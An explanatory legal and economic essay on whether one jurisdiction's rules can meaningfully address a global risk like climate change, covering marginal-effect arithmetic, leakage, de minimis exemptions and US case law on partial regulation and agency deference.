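# Must one jurisdiction's rules solve a global risk on their own? The legal tests, from climate change to frontier AI

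## What the question is and where it arises in law

Greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, so the warming in any one country depends on what all countries emit. This makes climate change a globally mixed risk, meaning that activity in many countries produces it together and nobody can trace the harm in one place to that place's own activity. Yet national and state governments write most of the binding rules, and opponents often object that one jurisdiction cannot solve the problem.

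Suppose a country that emits 2% of the world's carbon dioxide passes a law that forces its heavy industry to make expensive cuts in emissions. A cement company challenges the law in court. It accepts the science of climate change but argues that even shutting every kiln in the country would not measurably change global temperatures, so it is paying for nothing.

Politicians argue this way too. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, told the Bundestag on 9 July 2025 that Germany accounts for roughly 2% of the problem, and that a climate-neutral Germany would not prevent a single flood or wildfire. EUfactcheck's *If Germany became climate neutral tomorrow* rated the statement mostly true, though it put Germany's share of 2024 greenhouse gas emissions at 1.27%. In *'We're only 1% of emissions'*, written for a British think tank that favours climate action, Vowell counted more than 200 national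 newspaper articles containing a version of the claim, from 27 countries that together emit over 21% of the world's carbon dioxide.

### Contribution, marginal effect and sufficiency

The cement company mixes up three things in its complaint. A jurisdiction's contribution is its share of the activity that creates a risk. The marginal effect of a rule is how much the rule changes the risk if everything else stays fixed. Sufficiency is whether the rule would remove all or most of the risk without action by others.

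The country's contribution was 2% of world emissions. If the law halves it, the marginal effect is to avoid the warming that 1% of world emissions would have caused, which is small but not zero. The law plainly fails on sufficiency, but so would any other country's. A court that demanded sufficiency would therefore have to strike down every national climate law. According to The Guardian's *Small-emitting nations account for 32% of global emissions* (2026), China, the largest emitter, produced 31.8% of carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, so even if it eliminated them all, more than two thirds of the total would remain.

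Contribution and marginal effect can also differ. A country may produce 10% of world emissions, a large contribution, but pass a law that only requires companies to publish a number once a year, which may have no marginal effect. Conversely, if a disease survives in only one country, with a handful of cases, that country's historical share of cases might be tiny, but its vaccination programme determines whether the disease returns everywhere else.

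### How much one cut changes

Let E be the total activity worldwide and R(E) the risk that it produces. A rule that cuts activity by an amount c has the marginal effect

R(E) − R(E − c).

The answer depends on the shape of R, which is unusually simple for carbon dioxide if E is the total amount people have ever emitted and R is the resulting warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, found in 2021 that warming rises almost linearly with total emissions, by about 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. If k is that slope, the marginal effect of the cut is approximately k × c, which does not depend on E. Other countries' emissions determine how hot the world gets, but they hardly alter how much warming this country's cut avoids, so the cut reduces warming even if no other country joins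 in.

A country that produces 2% of the world's emissions from energy use would achieve little by cutting them alone. Those emissions totalled 34.6 billion tonnes in 2022, so the country's share was about 0.7 billion. If it stopped emitting for 25 years, it would keep about 17 billion tonnes out of the air, and by the IPCC's best estimate the world would be 0.008 °C cooler.

The straight line describes carbon dioxide but not methane, which is short-lived. It also describes temperature, and harm may well rise faster than temperature, in which case each tonne does more damage if others keep emitting. Some harms may also have thresholds, such as the abrupt loss of an ice sheet, which the IPCC does not rule out. Suppose a harm H occurs only if E passes some level T. The cut then prevents the harm only if T lies between E − c and E. If T is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width W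 that includes this gap, the chance that the cut prevents the harm is c/W. Its expected benefit is H × c/W, which is again proportional to the size of the cut. But the benefit is now a small chance of preventing a large harm, rather than a small certain gain. That is awkward in court, because the rule will probably make no difference to that harm.

Many versions of the objection rest instead on the effect being too small to measure. Robson, in *#DoEDeepDive*, a newsletter sceptical of climate policy, quotes a 2025 US Department of Energy report on American cars and light trucks. These vehicles emit 3.0% of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide, so eliminating their emissions would reduce the warming trend by at most about 3%. Scientists know the recent trend only to within about 15% either way, and the report concludes that the effect would be "far below the limits of measurability".

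Measurability is a poor test, although the arithmetic is correct and uses the same proportional model, in which 3% of emissions cause 3% of the warming. Under a 15% threshold, the whole United States, at 12.7% of emissions, would also fall short, and China would be the only country whose emissions mattered. Even joint action can fail such a test for years. The IPCC found no detectable climate response to the worldwide fall in emissions during the 2020 pandemic, and it expects the difference between very low and very high emissions to take around 20 years to emerge from natural variability. A judge who required a measurable result within a decade would therefore have to call a treaty futile even if every country obeyed it.

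### Summed effort and the weakest participant

Some shared risks don't add up like this. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually treated the supply of a public good (something everyone enjoys once it exists) as the sum of what each person provides, although in some cases it is the smallest or largest individual contribution.

Suppose three countries put 10, 8 and 2 units of effort into some common protection. If their efforts add up, the world has 20 units of protection. If the weakest participant sets the level, as with three stretches of one sea wall, it has 2. If only the best attempt counts, it has 10. If the leading country then raises its effort from 10 to 12, the sum and the maximum each rise by 2, but the minimum stays the same. So where the weakest participant sets the level, a stricter rule in an already strict country adds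 no protection, and only more effort by the weakest country does.

Some cases fall between the simple sum and the weakest-link rule. In a later correction, Hirshleifer ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight. Weights of one on every contribution produce the simple sum, and a weight of one on the smallest with zero on the rest produces the weakest-link rule. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼ on efforts of 2, 8 and 10, the leader's two extra units add half a unit to the total, so the leader's rule keeps a quarter of the value it would have under the simple sum.

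Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* illustrates the best-attempt case with an asteroid on course for the Earth. One successful deflection saves everybody, and the incentive to pay for it is so strong that somebody will. Cutting carbon dioxide is a summed-effort problem, in which extra cuts in one place can make up for a shortfall in another. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which groups had to reach a collective target without knowing exactly how high it was. The uncertainty did not change how much people gave when contributions were added together, but it was particularly damaging when the lowest contribution decided the outcome, since nobody could compensate for one person giving too little.

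So one jurisdiction's rule is sometimes futile, depending on the kind of risk. The dispute over rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) is partly about which of these patterns fits.

### A hundred small emitters

If 100 emitters each cause 1% of a harm, and a rule exempts any share of 1% or less, all 100 are exempt and the whole harm remains, even though each emitter is right that its own share is small. EUfactcheck reports that Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist at Potsdam, answered Merz with a similar argument. He asked whether nobody would have to do anything if the world were divided into 50 groups with 2% each.

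An exemption for small sources can make sense. If one emitter causes 90% of a harm and ten others cause 1% each, a regulator can exempt the ten, avoid a good deal of paperwork and still address 90% of the harm. Whether the exemption makes sense depends on how much of the total the small sources make up together. For carbon dioxide, that share is large. By The Guardian's count, countries that each emitted less than 2% of the world total in 2024 together emitted 32.8%, slightly more than China.

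The size of a share also depends on how the emitter is defined. If the country with a 2% share were split in two, each half would have 1%. Its cement industry alone has a smaller share still. If a small share were reason enough not to regulate, judging the economy one sector at a time would leave no sector worth regulating. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles partly on the ground of their "futility". A legal commentary, JD Supra's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards*, observed that the same reasoning would apply to power plants, which emit less than vehicles do.

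Lawyers call a matter de minimis when it is too small for the law to take into account. According to *When the Exemption Becomes the Rule* (2020), American courts usually let agencies exempt such matters unless the wording of the statute is "extraordinarily rigid". In *Waterkeeper v. EPA*, however, the judges treated a small benefit as different from no benefit. They struck down an exemption from reporting duties because the record showed that the reports might do some good.

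### The cost of a rule that does nothing

The cement company still has a serious point, because a costly rule with no effect wastes money that could have gone elsewhere. Garcia-Gibson (2022), in *Does my country make a difference to climate change?*, grants that the money might do far more good in healthcare, then responds by estimating the damage from emissions. He takes a range from a survey of experts, at the low end of which a tonne of carbon dioxide causes $80 of harm. He puts one per cent of a year's world emissions at 400 million tonnes, which therefore causes at least $32 billion of damage, along with around 90,000 expected temperature-related deaths by 2100.

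At his price, the 2% country's 0.7 billion tonnes cause about $55 billion of damage a year. A law that ended those emissions for $20 billion a year would be well worth it for the world, but one that cost $100 billion would not, unless it brought other benefits such as cleaner air. The country's small share of emissions doesn't settle either case, but it does affect who gains. If the country suffers 2% of the world's climate damage, only about $1 billion of the $55 billion benefit goes to its own people, and the $20 billion law looks like a very bad deal for those who pay for it. Much of the disagreement about "futile" rules is about whether benefits to foreigners count, which depends on the particular statute or constitution.

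A rule can also literally have no effect. If the cement makers move abroad, or builders switch to imported cement, emissions fall at home and rise elsewhere. Displacement, which economists often call leakage, occurs when regulated activity moves to places without the rule and offsets some or all of the rule's effect. If a fraction d of the cut reappears abroad, the remaining effect is k × c × (1 − d). At d = 0.3, 70% of the effect remains. At d = 1, none remains, and the company is right that the rule has no effect. If the foreign plants are dirtier, d can exceed 1, which means the rule increases total emissions.

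The size of d depends on the industry. A power station that serves one city cannot easily leave, while a smelter that sells on the world market can. Robson raises the extreme case, in which half the world cuts emissions and the other half responds by increasing its own by the same amount. Evidence is needed to show that the other half would respond this way. Garcia-Gibson makes the opposite claim, which also needs evidence. He argues that countries that move early make clean technology cheaper for others and reassure governments that will act only if others do. If he is right, part of the response abroad reduces emissions, and d could be negative.

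### Who has to prove what

Courts hear arguments about small effects in four settings, and the burden of proof differs between them. The side that bears the burden loses when the evidence leaves a point open. This matters more than usual here because nobody can observe the effect of one country's rule on the climate, so the side that must prove it starts at a disadvantage.

The standard of review is how bad a decision must be before a judge will overturn it. Under the most lenient standards, a law survives if any legitimate reason could support it. Under the strictest, the government must show that it needed this law and that no milder measure would have worked. Deference is a court's practice of accepting another body's reasonable judgment in place of its own. Suppose the environment ministry estimates that a rule will avoid 0.008 °C of warming and the company's expert says 0.004 °C. A deferential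 judge checks only whether the ministry reached its figure sensibly, while a judge who does not defer decides which figure is better.

Usually, as in the cement case, a regulated party challenges a rule. It argues that the rule is unauthorised or unreasonable because its marginal effect is immaterial (the futility argument), and it normally carries the burden of proof. One exception is when an EU member state restricts the free movement of goods. The state then has to justify the restriction, which includes showing that it is suitable for its aim.

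Sometimes a claimant wants more regulation. Residents of a flood-prone town might sue their government for doing too little, and the government might reply with the small-share argument, that it has no duty to act because its contribution is tiny. The residents bear the burden of proof, and in US federal courts they must also show at the outset that a court order would probably relieve their injury at least in part. Claimants may instead challenge an exemption, as environmental groups did in *Center for Biological Diversity v. EPA* (2013, opinion by Tatel). The agency had deferred rules on carbon dioxide from non-fossil sources such as ethanol for three years, and defended the delay partly as de minimis and partly as regulating one step at a time. The groups called this arbitrary and capricious, the American term for an agency decision without adequate reasons.

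When an agency repeals its own rule, the government argues that the rule is futile, and the rule's supporters become the challengers, who must show in court that the repeal is unlawful. The agency must give reasons that fit its evidence and explain why it changed its position. Courts' deference to agencies on questions of fact can therefore protect a rule under one administration and its repeal under the next.

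The remaining objectors are other governments. In a World Trade Organization dispute, the complaining country must first show that a measure breaches trade rules, and the regulating country must then prove that an exception covers it. Inside a federation, whoever claims that federal law overrides a state's law generally has to prove it. Displacement is a major cause of these disputes. A country that wants to stop its cement industry from moving abroad will be tempted to apply the same rule to imported cement. Foreign producers, who had no vote on the rule, then bear its costs too.

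## US legislatures may act one step at a time, 1935 to 2015

Suppose that an American state had passed the cement law. The company could challenge it on two grounds under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. The Due Process Clause protects liberty and property against arbitrary laws, and the company would argue that a law too weak to affect the climate is arbitrary. The Equal Protection Clause requires a reason for treating similar people differently, and the company would object that the law leaves steelworks alone. The US Supreme Court rejected both kinds of argument in cases about dentists, delivery trucks and spectacles, long before anyone made them about the climate.

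### From dentists to cable television

A 1933 Oregon law let the state revoke a dentist's licence for advertising prices, free examinations, painless operations or superior skill, or for putting up a sign with a picture of a tooth. A Portland dentist who had built a large practice on such advertisements sued, arguing that his were truthful and that other professions escaped the rule. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Semler v. Oregon State Board of Dental Examiners* (1935). Chief Justice Hughes wrote that Oregon did not have to "strike at all evils at the same time or in the same way" and could deal with each profession according to the public's needs. The state could also ban a whole class of advertisement because quacks often used it, even if some honest dentists did too.

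Other professions' advertisements are arguably a separate problem from dentists', but in *Railway Express Agency, Inc. v. New York* (1949), the advertisements the city still allowed added to the same hazard as those it banned. New York City prohibited advertising on vehicles but let owners advertise their own business on their own delivery trucks. Railway Express, which ran about 1,900 trucks in the city and sold space on their sides, was fined for carrying posters for Camel cigarettes, a circus and a radio station. The local courts had explained the ban as a safety measure, since posters distract drivers and pedestrians. But a cigarette poster is just as distracting on a cigarette dealer's truck, where it was legal, and the bright displays on Times Square may have distracted more people than any truck.

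Justice Douglas, writing for the Supreme Court, said that judges do not weigh the evidence on whether a traffic rule is sound. He reasoned that the city might have concluded that owners who advertise their own goods cause less of a problem, and that the Court was not omniscient enough to say otherwise. He called the Times Square displays "immaterial", because equal protection does not require a city to remove every evil of one kind or none at all. The ban would therefore have stood even if posters for hire had been only a small part of the distraction on New York's streets.

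*Williamson v. Lee Optical Co.* (1955) concerned an Oklahoma law that barred opticians, who grind lenses and fit frames, from fitting or replacing lenses without a prescription from an optometrist or eye doctor. Opticians needed one even to put a customer's old lenses into new frames, although a federal trial court found that they could work out a lens's power from a broken fragment. The law exempted sellers of ready-made glasses. The trial court struck down several parts of the law, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored them.

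Douglas, again writing for the Court, conceded that the law might be needless and wasteful in many cases. But he suggested that the legislature might have thought opticians needed a prescription often enough to justify requiring one every time, or that eye examinations detect so many hidden diseases that any change of glasses should involve a medical expert. He cited no evidence that Oklahoma's legislators had thought either of these things. On the exemption for ready-made glasses, he wrote that reform "may take one step at a time", beginning with the part of a problem that the legislature finds most acute. The record did not show whether ready-made glasses were more than a minor business in Oklahoma, and Douglas counted that gap against the opticians. The Court later applied the one-step idea to greenhouse gases in Massachusetts v. EPA (2007).

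An encyclopedia entry, *Williamson v. Lee Optical*, ranks the decision among the most significant after the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of economic regulation in the 1930s. Earlier in the century the Court had used the Due Process Clause to strike down business regulations that it considered unwise. Douglas announced that the Court would no longer do this, and that people who disliked such laws should vote against the legislators.

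The Court applied the same approach to an environmental law in Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery (1981). Minnesota had banned milk in plastic throwaway containers but still allowed cardboard cartons. Its legislature said it wanted to reduce solid waste, energy waste and the depletion of natural resources. After hearing evidence, a state trial court found that the ban would not achieve these aims and that its real purpose was to help parts of the local dairy and pulpwood industries. The Supreme Court upheld the ban anyway. It held that the evidence was at least debatable and that legislators could rationally have believed the ban might encourage better packaging, so judges should not decide whether it would.

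By this point a challenger could prove its facts at trial and still lose the case. The cement company's economists might likewise persuade a trial judge that every tonne of lost production would reappear abroad, but the state could keep its law if legislators might reasonably have expected some of the production to stay.

The Court went furthest in *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993). A 1984 federal statute required cable television systems to obtain a franchise from the local authorities. It exempted systems that served only buildings under common ownership or management and whose wires did not use public streets. An operator with a dish on one roof and wires to the building next door therefore needed a franchise unless the buildings shared an owner or manager. An appeals court could think of no reason for this distinction, so it asked the Federal Communications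 Commission, the agency in charge, for one. The commission replied that it knew of none beyond those one of the judges had already suggested.

That would have been enough to strike down the line if the commission had drawn it, since an agency must defend its rules with reasons it actually gave. But Congress had drawn it, so the Supreme Court looked for reasons Congress might have had. One was that a single landlord could bargain for all the tenants, who would then need less protection. Another was that on a block with many owners, the first operator to install a dish could wire the neighbouring buildings so cheaply that no rival could compete. It did not matter whether anyone in Congress had thought of either reason. The challenger must disprove every conceivable reason for a law, and those reasons may be speculation without evidence. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called this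 approach "tantamount to no review at all".

Under this test, which lawyers call rational-basis review, the cement law would be very hard to overturn. The state would not need to prove that its cut avoids 0.008 °C of warming, or that anyone could detect the difference. It could regulate cement and never regulate steel, since Oklahoma did not have to promise to regulate ready-made glasses next.

New York could have taken down the Times Square displays and chose not to, whereas a US state facing climate change cannot regulate kilns in Asia. Other governments would have to take the later steps, and they may never do so. The cases do not address that situation directly, but they give little reason to think it would matter. If a legislature may ignore a source of harm that it could regulate, it would be odd to penalise it for ignoring one that it cannot regulate.

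### Jackson's worry about picking on the few

Justice Jackson voted with the majority in Railway Express but wrote separately because he thought the Court was too willing to accept laws that address only part of a problem. He pointed out that when judges strike down a law under the Due Process Clause, they usually stop every level of government from regulating the conduct at all. When they strike one down under the Equal Protection Clause, they only force the government to regulate more widely. He preferred equal protection as a check on bad laws for this reason, and because officials who can choose a few targets avoid the political backlash they would face for imposing the same burden on everyone. A ban on all vehicle advertising in New York would have met opposition from the big newspapers, which used it extensively.

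Jackson also denied that reducing a harm is enough to justify a partial law, since many indefensible distinctions would reduce it too. A ban on posters only on trucks whose owners' surnames began with A to M would have removed a good deal of distraction, but it would have treated those owners unfairly. Jackson voted to uphold the actual ban only because American law had long treated people who do something for hire differently from those who do it for themselves, especially on public roads.

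The simplest defence of a climate law, that a small cut in emissions is better than none, shows that the law does some good but doesn't explain why the burden should fall on the particular people it regulates. Oklahoma's opticians had grounds to be suspicious about why it fell on them. The Institute for Justice's *Williamson v. Lee Optical (1955)*, an account by a libertarian law firm, notes that Lee Optical belonged to the Texas owner of a national chain, and that the Oklahoma law also kept out-of-state eyeglass retailers from advertising, which presumably suited local optometrists. Rational-basis review gives a judge almost no way to act on such a suspicion, as the plastics industry found in Minnesota.

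Jackson's worry has much less force when a law covers every emitter in a state and leaves out only those abroad. Such a law exempts no one the state can regulate, and the people who bear its costs can vote against the legislators who passed it. The worry has more force when a law puts most of its costs on producers in other states.

### When a law must work to a material degree

The Oregon, New York and Oklahoma laws all restricted advertising, which the courts then treated as an ordinary business activity. In the 1970s the Supreme Court began to protect advertising under the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. A state that wanted to stop dentists from truthfully advertising their prices would now face a much harder legal test.

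That test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York's utility regulator had banned electric utilities from promoting the use of electricity, at first because of a fuel shortage and later to save energy. Under the test, the government may restrict truthful advertising about something legal only if the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary. Justice Powell found that the ban did directly advance energy conservation, since advertising raises demand and the company would hardly have challenged the ban otherwise. He did not ask how much of the country's energy problem one utility's advertisements caused. The ban failed because it was too broad, covering even advertisements for equipment that would save electricity.

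The Supreme Court tightened the requirement of direct effect in Edenfield v. Fane (1993). Scott Fane, an accountant in Florida, wanted to telephone potential business clients, which the state's accountancy board prohibited. The board said that accountants who solicit clients might deceive them or become too eager to please them. It had no studies to support this, and the Court ruled for Fane by eight votes to one, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia records. A government that restricts commercial speech must show that the harms are real and that its restriction will relieve them "to a material degree".

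This rule places the burden of proof on the opposite side from Beach, which was decided only weeks later, and conjecture is not enough to meet it. In *Beckwith v. Department of Business & Professional Regulation*, a case involving the state's board of hearing aid specialists, a Florida appeal court applied the rule and found that the department's whole argument on the point was speculation about what might happen.

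For a globally mixed risk, whether a rule's effect is material depends on the aim it is measured against. Suppose a state bans advertisements for petrol cars and cuts its own fuel use by 3%. That effect is probably material if the state's stated aim is to reduce its fuel use, but if the aim is to limit global warming, the effect is too small to measure. Central Hudson supports measuring against the local aim, because Powell treated any fall in electricity demand as progress towards conservation. But the case did not decide the question, and a well-advised state would describe its aim narrowly.

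Rubin v. Coors Brewing Co. (1995) shows how exceptions can make a law fail this test. A 1935 federal statute prohibited brewers from printing alcohol content on beer labels. The government defended it as a way to prevent "strength wars", in which brewers compete to sell the strongest beer. The Supreme Court accepted that aim, then looked at the rest of the rules. The federal ban on stating alcohol content in beer advertisements applied only in states that had a ban of their own, at most 18 of them, so brewers could advertise it in most of the country. They could also signal a strong beer by calling it "malt liquor". Federal law allowed distillers to print alcohol content on their labels and required makers of stronger wines to do so.

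The exceptions mattered because they let brewers do through advertisements what the label ban was supposed to stop. This was displacement between media rather than between countries. Oklahoma's exemption for ready-made glasses, by contrast, left some customers outside the law but did not undo whatever good the law did for the others.

### Laws that require disclosure

Governments also require businesses to say things, and courts usually treat those requirements more leniently. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio disciplined him partly because his ad did not mention that losing clients might still owe court costs, which many people would not distinguish from fees. The Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline. A state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial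 information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

The lawyer had also argued that Ohio's rule was underinclusive, meaning that it covered less than its purpose would suggest. The Court answered in a footnote that governments may generally attack problems piecemeal, except where a law affects rights so fundamental that the strictest review applies. The one-step idea thus also applied in free-speech law, at least to simple factual disclosures.

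National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra (2018) limited that leniency. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, including many run by opponents of abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply the Zauderer test because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinic's own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. It found that the law failed even intermediate scrutiny. California said it wanted to inform poor women about public services, but the law left out most of the state's nearly 1,000 community clinics, many of which served the same women. A second notice, for unlicensed clinics, failed the Zauderer test itself because California had not shown that patients were actually mistaken about whether the clinics were licensed.

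A partial disclosure law can survive, but it is much less likely to if a court decides that the required statement is controversial or concerns a business other than the speaker's own. A company that challenges an AI disclosure law on free-speech grounds will compare itself to the clinics.

### What a gap can reveal

Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011) and Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar (2015) both involved speech with the fullest constitutional protection. Most laws that restrict such speech because of its content face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and to tailor the law narrowly to it. Both laws were underinclusive, but the Supreme Court struck down only the one in Brown.

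California had prohibited the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. Its main expert testified that the games made children somewhat more aggressive, but admitted that the effect was about as large as that of television violence. He had reported similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons. California did not restrict these other sources, and a child could play the most violent games if a parent, or even an aunt or uncle, approved. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that such gaps raise serious doubts about whether a government is pursuing its stated aim or disfavouring one kind of speech.

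Scalia also wrote that the government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress towards its goals. The games industry's voluntary rating system already kept most violent games from being sold to children, and a law might have closed some of the remaining gap. A small marginal effect can therefore count heavily against a law under strict scrutiny, though it hardly matters under rational-basis review.

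The Florida rule barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money. Lanell Williams-Yulee, who was running for a county court, had signed a letter asking for contributions, and the state's highest court reprimanded her. She pointed out that Florida let a candidate's campaign committee ask for the same money, and let the candidate find out who gave it and write thank-you notes. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a majority of five, replied that even under strict scrutiny a state need not deal with every part of a problem at once. He reasoned that Florida had regulated the most troubling part, since a lawyer who may later appear in a judge's court will find it hard to refuse that judge's personal request for money.

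Scalia objected in dissent that Florida had no evidence that its ban would improve public trust in judges. Roberts accepted that nobody could document such an effect but still thought the interest genuine, which is surprisingly lenient for the Court's strictest test.

The two decisions are consistent when one compares the activities each law covered with those it left out. California's own expert gave evidence that the games and the cartoons did similar harm, so concern for children could not explain why the law covered only the games. Florida prohibited requests that were more troubling than the ones it permitted, as one would expect from a state that cared about public trust. A gap is suspicious when the law's stated aim can't explain it, especially if the gap lets people carry on as before, as it did with the beer labels.

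The reason a state's cement law leaves out foreign kilns can simply be that the state has no power over them. An exemption for the dirtiest kiln inside the state would be harder to explain. Even then, because the law is an ordinary economic regulation, a court would uphold it against the company's challenge if the court could imagine a legitimate reason for the exemption, such as saving jobs in a town with no other employer.

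## How far US courts defer to agencies on uncertain risks, 1976 to 2025

A company challenging emission limits on cement kilns has a better chance in court if an agency set the limits than if Congress did. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges must set aside an agency's rule if no statute authorises it or if it is arbitrary and capricious. The agency must also defend the rule with the reasons it gave at the time, which Congress did not have to do in the cable television case.

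Judges still defer substantially to agencies, especially on scientific questions. How much they defer depends on whether the dispute is about what the statute means, what the evidence shows or which policy is best. The argument that one jurisdiction's rules are futile against a global risk can involve all three.

### Lead from petrol, food and paint

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. The Clean Air Act let the agency regulate any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous at high doses. But most people took in more lead from food than from any other source, some children ate flakes of old paint, and lead in the blood has the same effect wherever it came from.

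Ethyl Corporation and other manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove that petrol "in and of itself" caused actual harm. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to national regulations, initially ruled in their favour. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) summarises the ruling, which required the EPA to show that cars added a measurable amount of lead to the human body and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

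All nine judges then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 1976). Judge Wright reasoned that people can be in danger without coming to harm, so the EPA could act before anyone had proved an injury. Danger depends on the probability and severity of a harm, so a small chance of a very severe harm may count as danger. The EPA could also rely on trends, imperfect data and theoretical projections, but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

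Wright rejected the idea that petrol had to be dangerous by itself. Suppose a person has 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from the air, which is harmless, and another 30 from food. The total of 60 is a definite threat, but nobody could regulate either source if each had to be dangerous alone.

In the notation used earlier, Ethyl wanted the court to look at R(c), the risk if petrol were the only source of lead. The marginal effect of removing lead from petrol is R(E) − R(E − c). The EPA treated blood levels above 40 as a warning sign, so with c = 30 and E = 60, R(c) is roughly zero, but removing the lead from petrol brings the person's level down to 30, below the warning level. For carbon dioxide, whose warming effect is linear, the two quantities are about equal. But removing one country's share of carbon dioxide usually doesn't bring the total down to a safe level, which makes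 the climate case harder than Wright's example.

In a footnote, he wrote that petrol had to make more than a minimal contribution to people's total lead exposure. He accepted the EPA's view that the contribution had to be "significant", but gave no percentage. Cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air, so this was an easy case. He added that the incremental effect of lead from petrol is relevant to whether controlling additives is a fruitful way to attack the problem, but doesn't determine whether health is in danger.

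Both sides in the dispute over the EPA's 2026 repeal of its vehicle standards cite Ethyl. Supporters of the standards can quote Wright on cumulative exposure, and opponents can quote the footnote. The most natural reading is that an agency's power to regulate depends on the source's contribution, while a rule's marginal effect matters when the agency decides how to use that power. On this reading, a small marginal effect doesn't make a rule unlawful. But the case doesn't settle whether 3% of the total is a significant contribution.

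Opponents of regulation can also point to Wright's remark that the D.C. Circuit might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead. The record ran to more than 10,000 pages and contained support for almost any conclusion, and the court only had to decide whether the EPA's was rational.

The lead rule also risked creating another hazard, because refiners would replace some of the lead with aromatic hydrocarbons, which can produce carcinogens when they burn. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to find, before banning an additive, that the likely substitute would be less dangerous. The EPA estimated that these emissions would fall by 69% with the lead rule and 72% without it, even if the agency kept weaker limits on exhaust fumes until 1980. The court considered the difference small enough to accept.

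### How large a risk must be

Benzene, a common industrial chemical, causes leukaemia in people who breathe a lot of it. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had very little evidence of leukaemia at or below 10. Instead it relied on its policy for all substances that cause cancer, which was to assume that no level is safe and set the lowest limit industry could achieve.

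OSHA expected its benzene rule to cost employers about $266 million for equipment and up to $205 million for other expenses in the first year. The rule would reduce benzene exposure for only about 35,000 workers. It left out more than 795,000 people who worked at petrol stations.

In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's stricter limit on workplace exposure to benzene by five votes to four. The statute allowed standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Justice Stevens, whose opinion had the support of three other justices on most points, wrote that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. Before regulating, OSHA had to show that the existing limit more likely than not left workers facing a significant risk, and that a change in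 practices could eliminate or lessen it. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote on a different ground, that Congress had given away too much of its own power.

Stevens said his requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well want to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour. An industry witness had estimated that benzene at existing levels would kill at most two people every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is a risk of at most 1 in 2,000 for each worker, or half the risk in Stevens's petrol example. But OSHA had rejected the estimate and offered none of its own, and Stevens held that the rule had to rest on findings the agency had actually made. In 1987 OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part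 per million again, this time with a risk estimate.

An agency can satisfy this test without proving its case to scientific standards. Stevens allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions about carcinogens if reputable scientists supported them, even if the resulting rules protected workers more than necessary.

Stevens also assumed that if a risk is significant, reducing it will probably bring significant benefits. That makes sense in a factory, where the employer's own benzene causes the problem, but not for a globally mixed risk like climate change, which can be very large even though one country's cement rule removes only a little of it. For such a rule, the requirement that it "lessen" the risk favours the regulator. Justice Powell, who agreed with most of Stevens's opinion, wrote separately that OSHA must find that the new limit would significantly reduce the hazard, a test much more favourable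 to a cement company.

Chief Justice Burger wrote in a separate opinion that OSHA, like a legislature, may focus on one aspect of a larger problem, but he warned it against extensive regulation of de minimis risks. He was writing about the size of the risk to a worker, so his warning doesn't necessarily apply to a small share of a large risk.

Officials have also used the Benzene test to justify leaving an industry alone. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, the Labor Department found too little evidence in 1985 that cotton dust in cottonseed oil mills posed a significant risk that lower exposure limits could substantially reduce. The medical experts had all recommended health checks for the workers.

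### Predictions at the edge of science

In the 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told licensing boards for new reactors to assume that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment after the disposal site was sealed. The country had no permanent disposal site at the time. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that the assumption hid a serious uncertainty. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983).

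Justice O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science, a court must generally be "at its most deferential". But Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had estimated the risks conservatively and disclosed the literature that cast doubt on the safe disposal of nuclear waste. A court would be less likely to defer to an agency that concealed contrary evidence.

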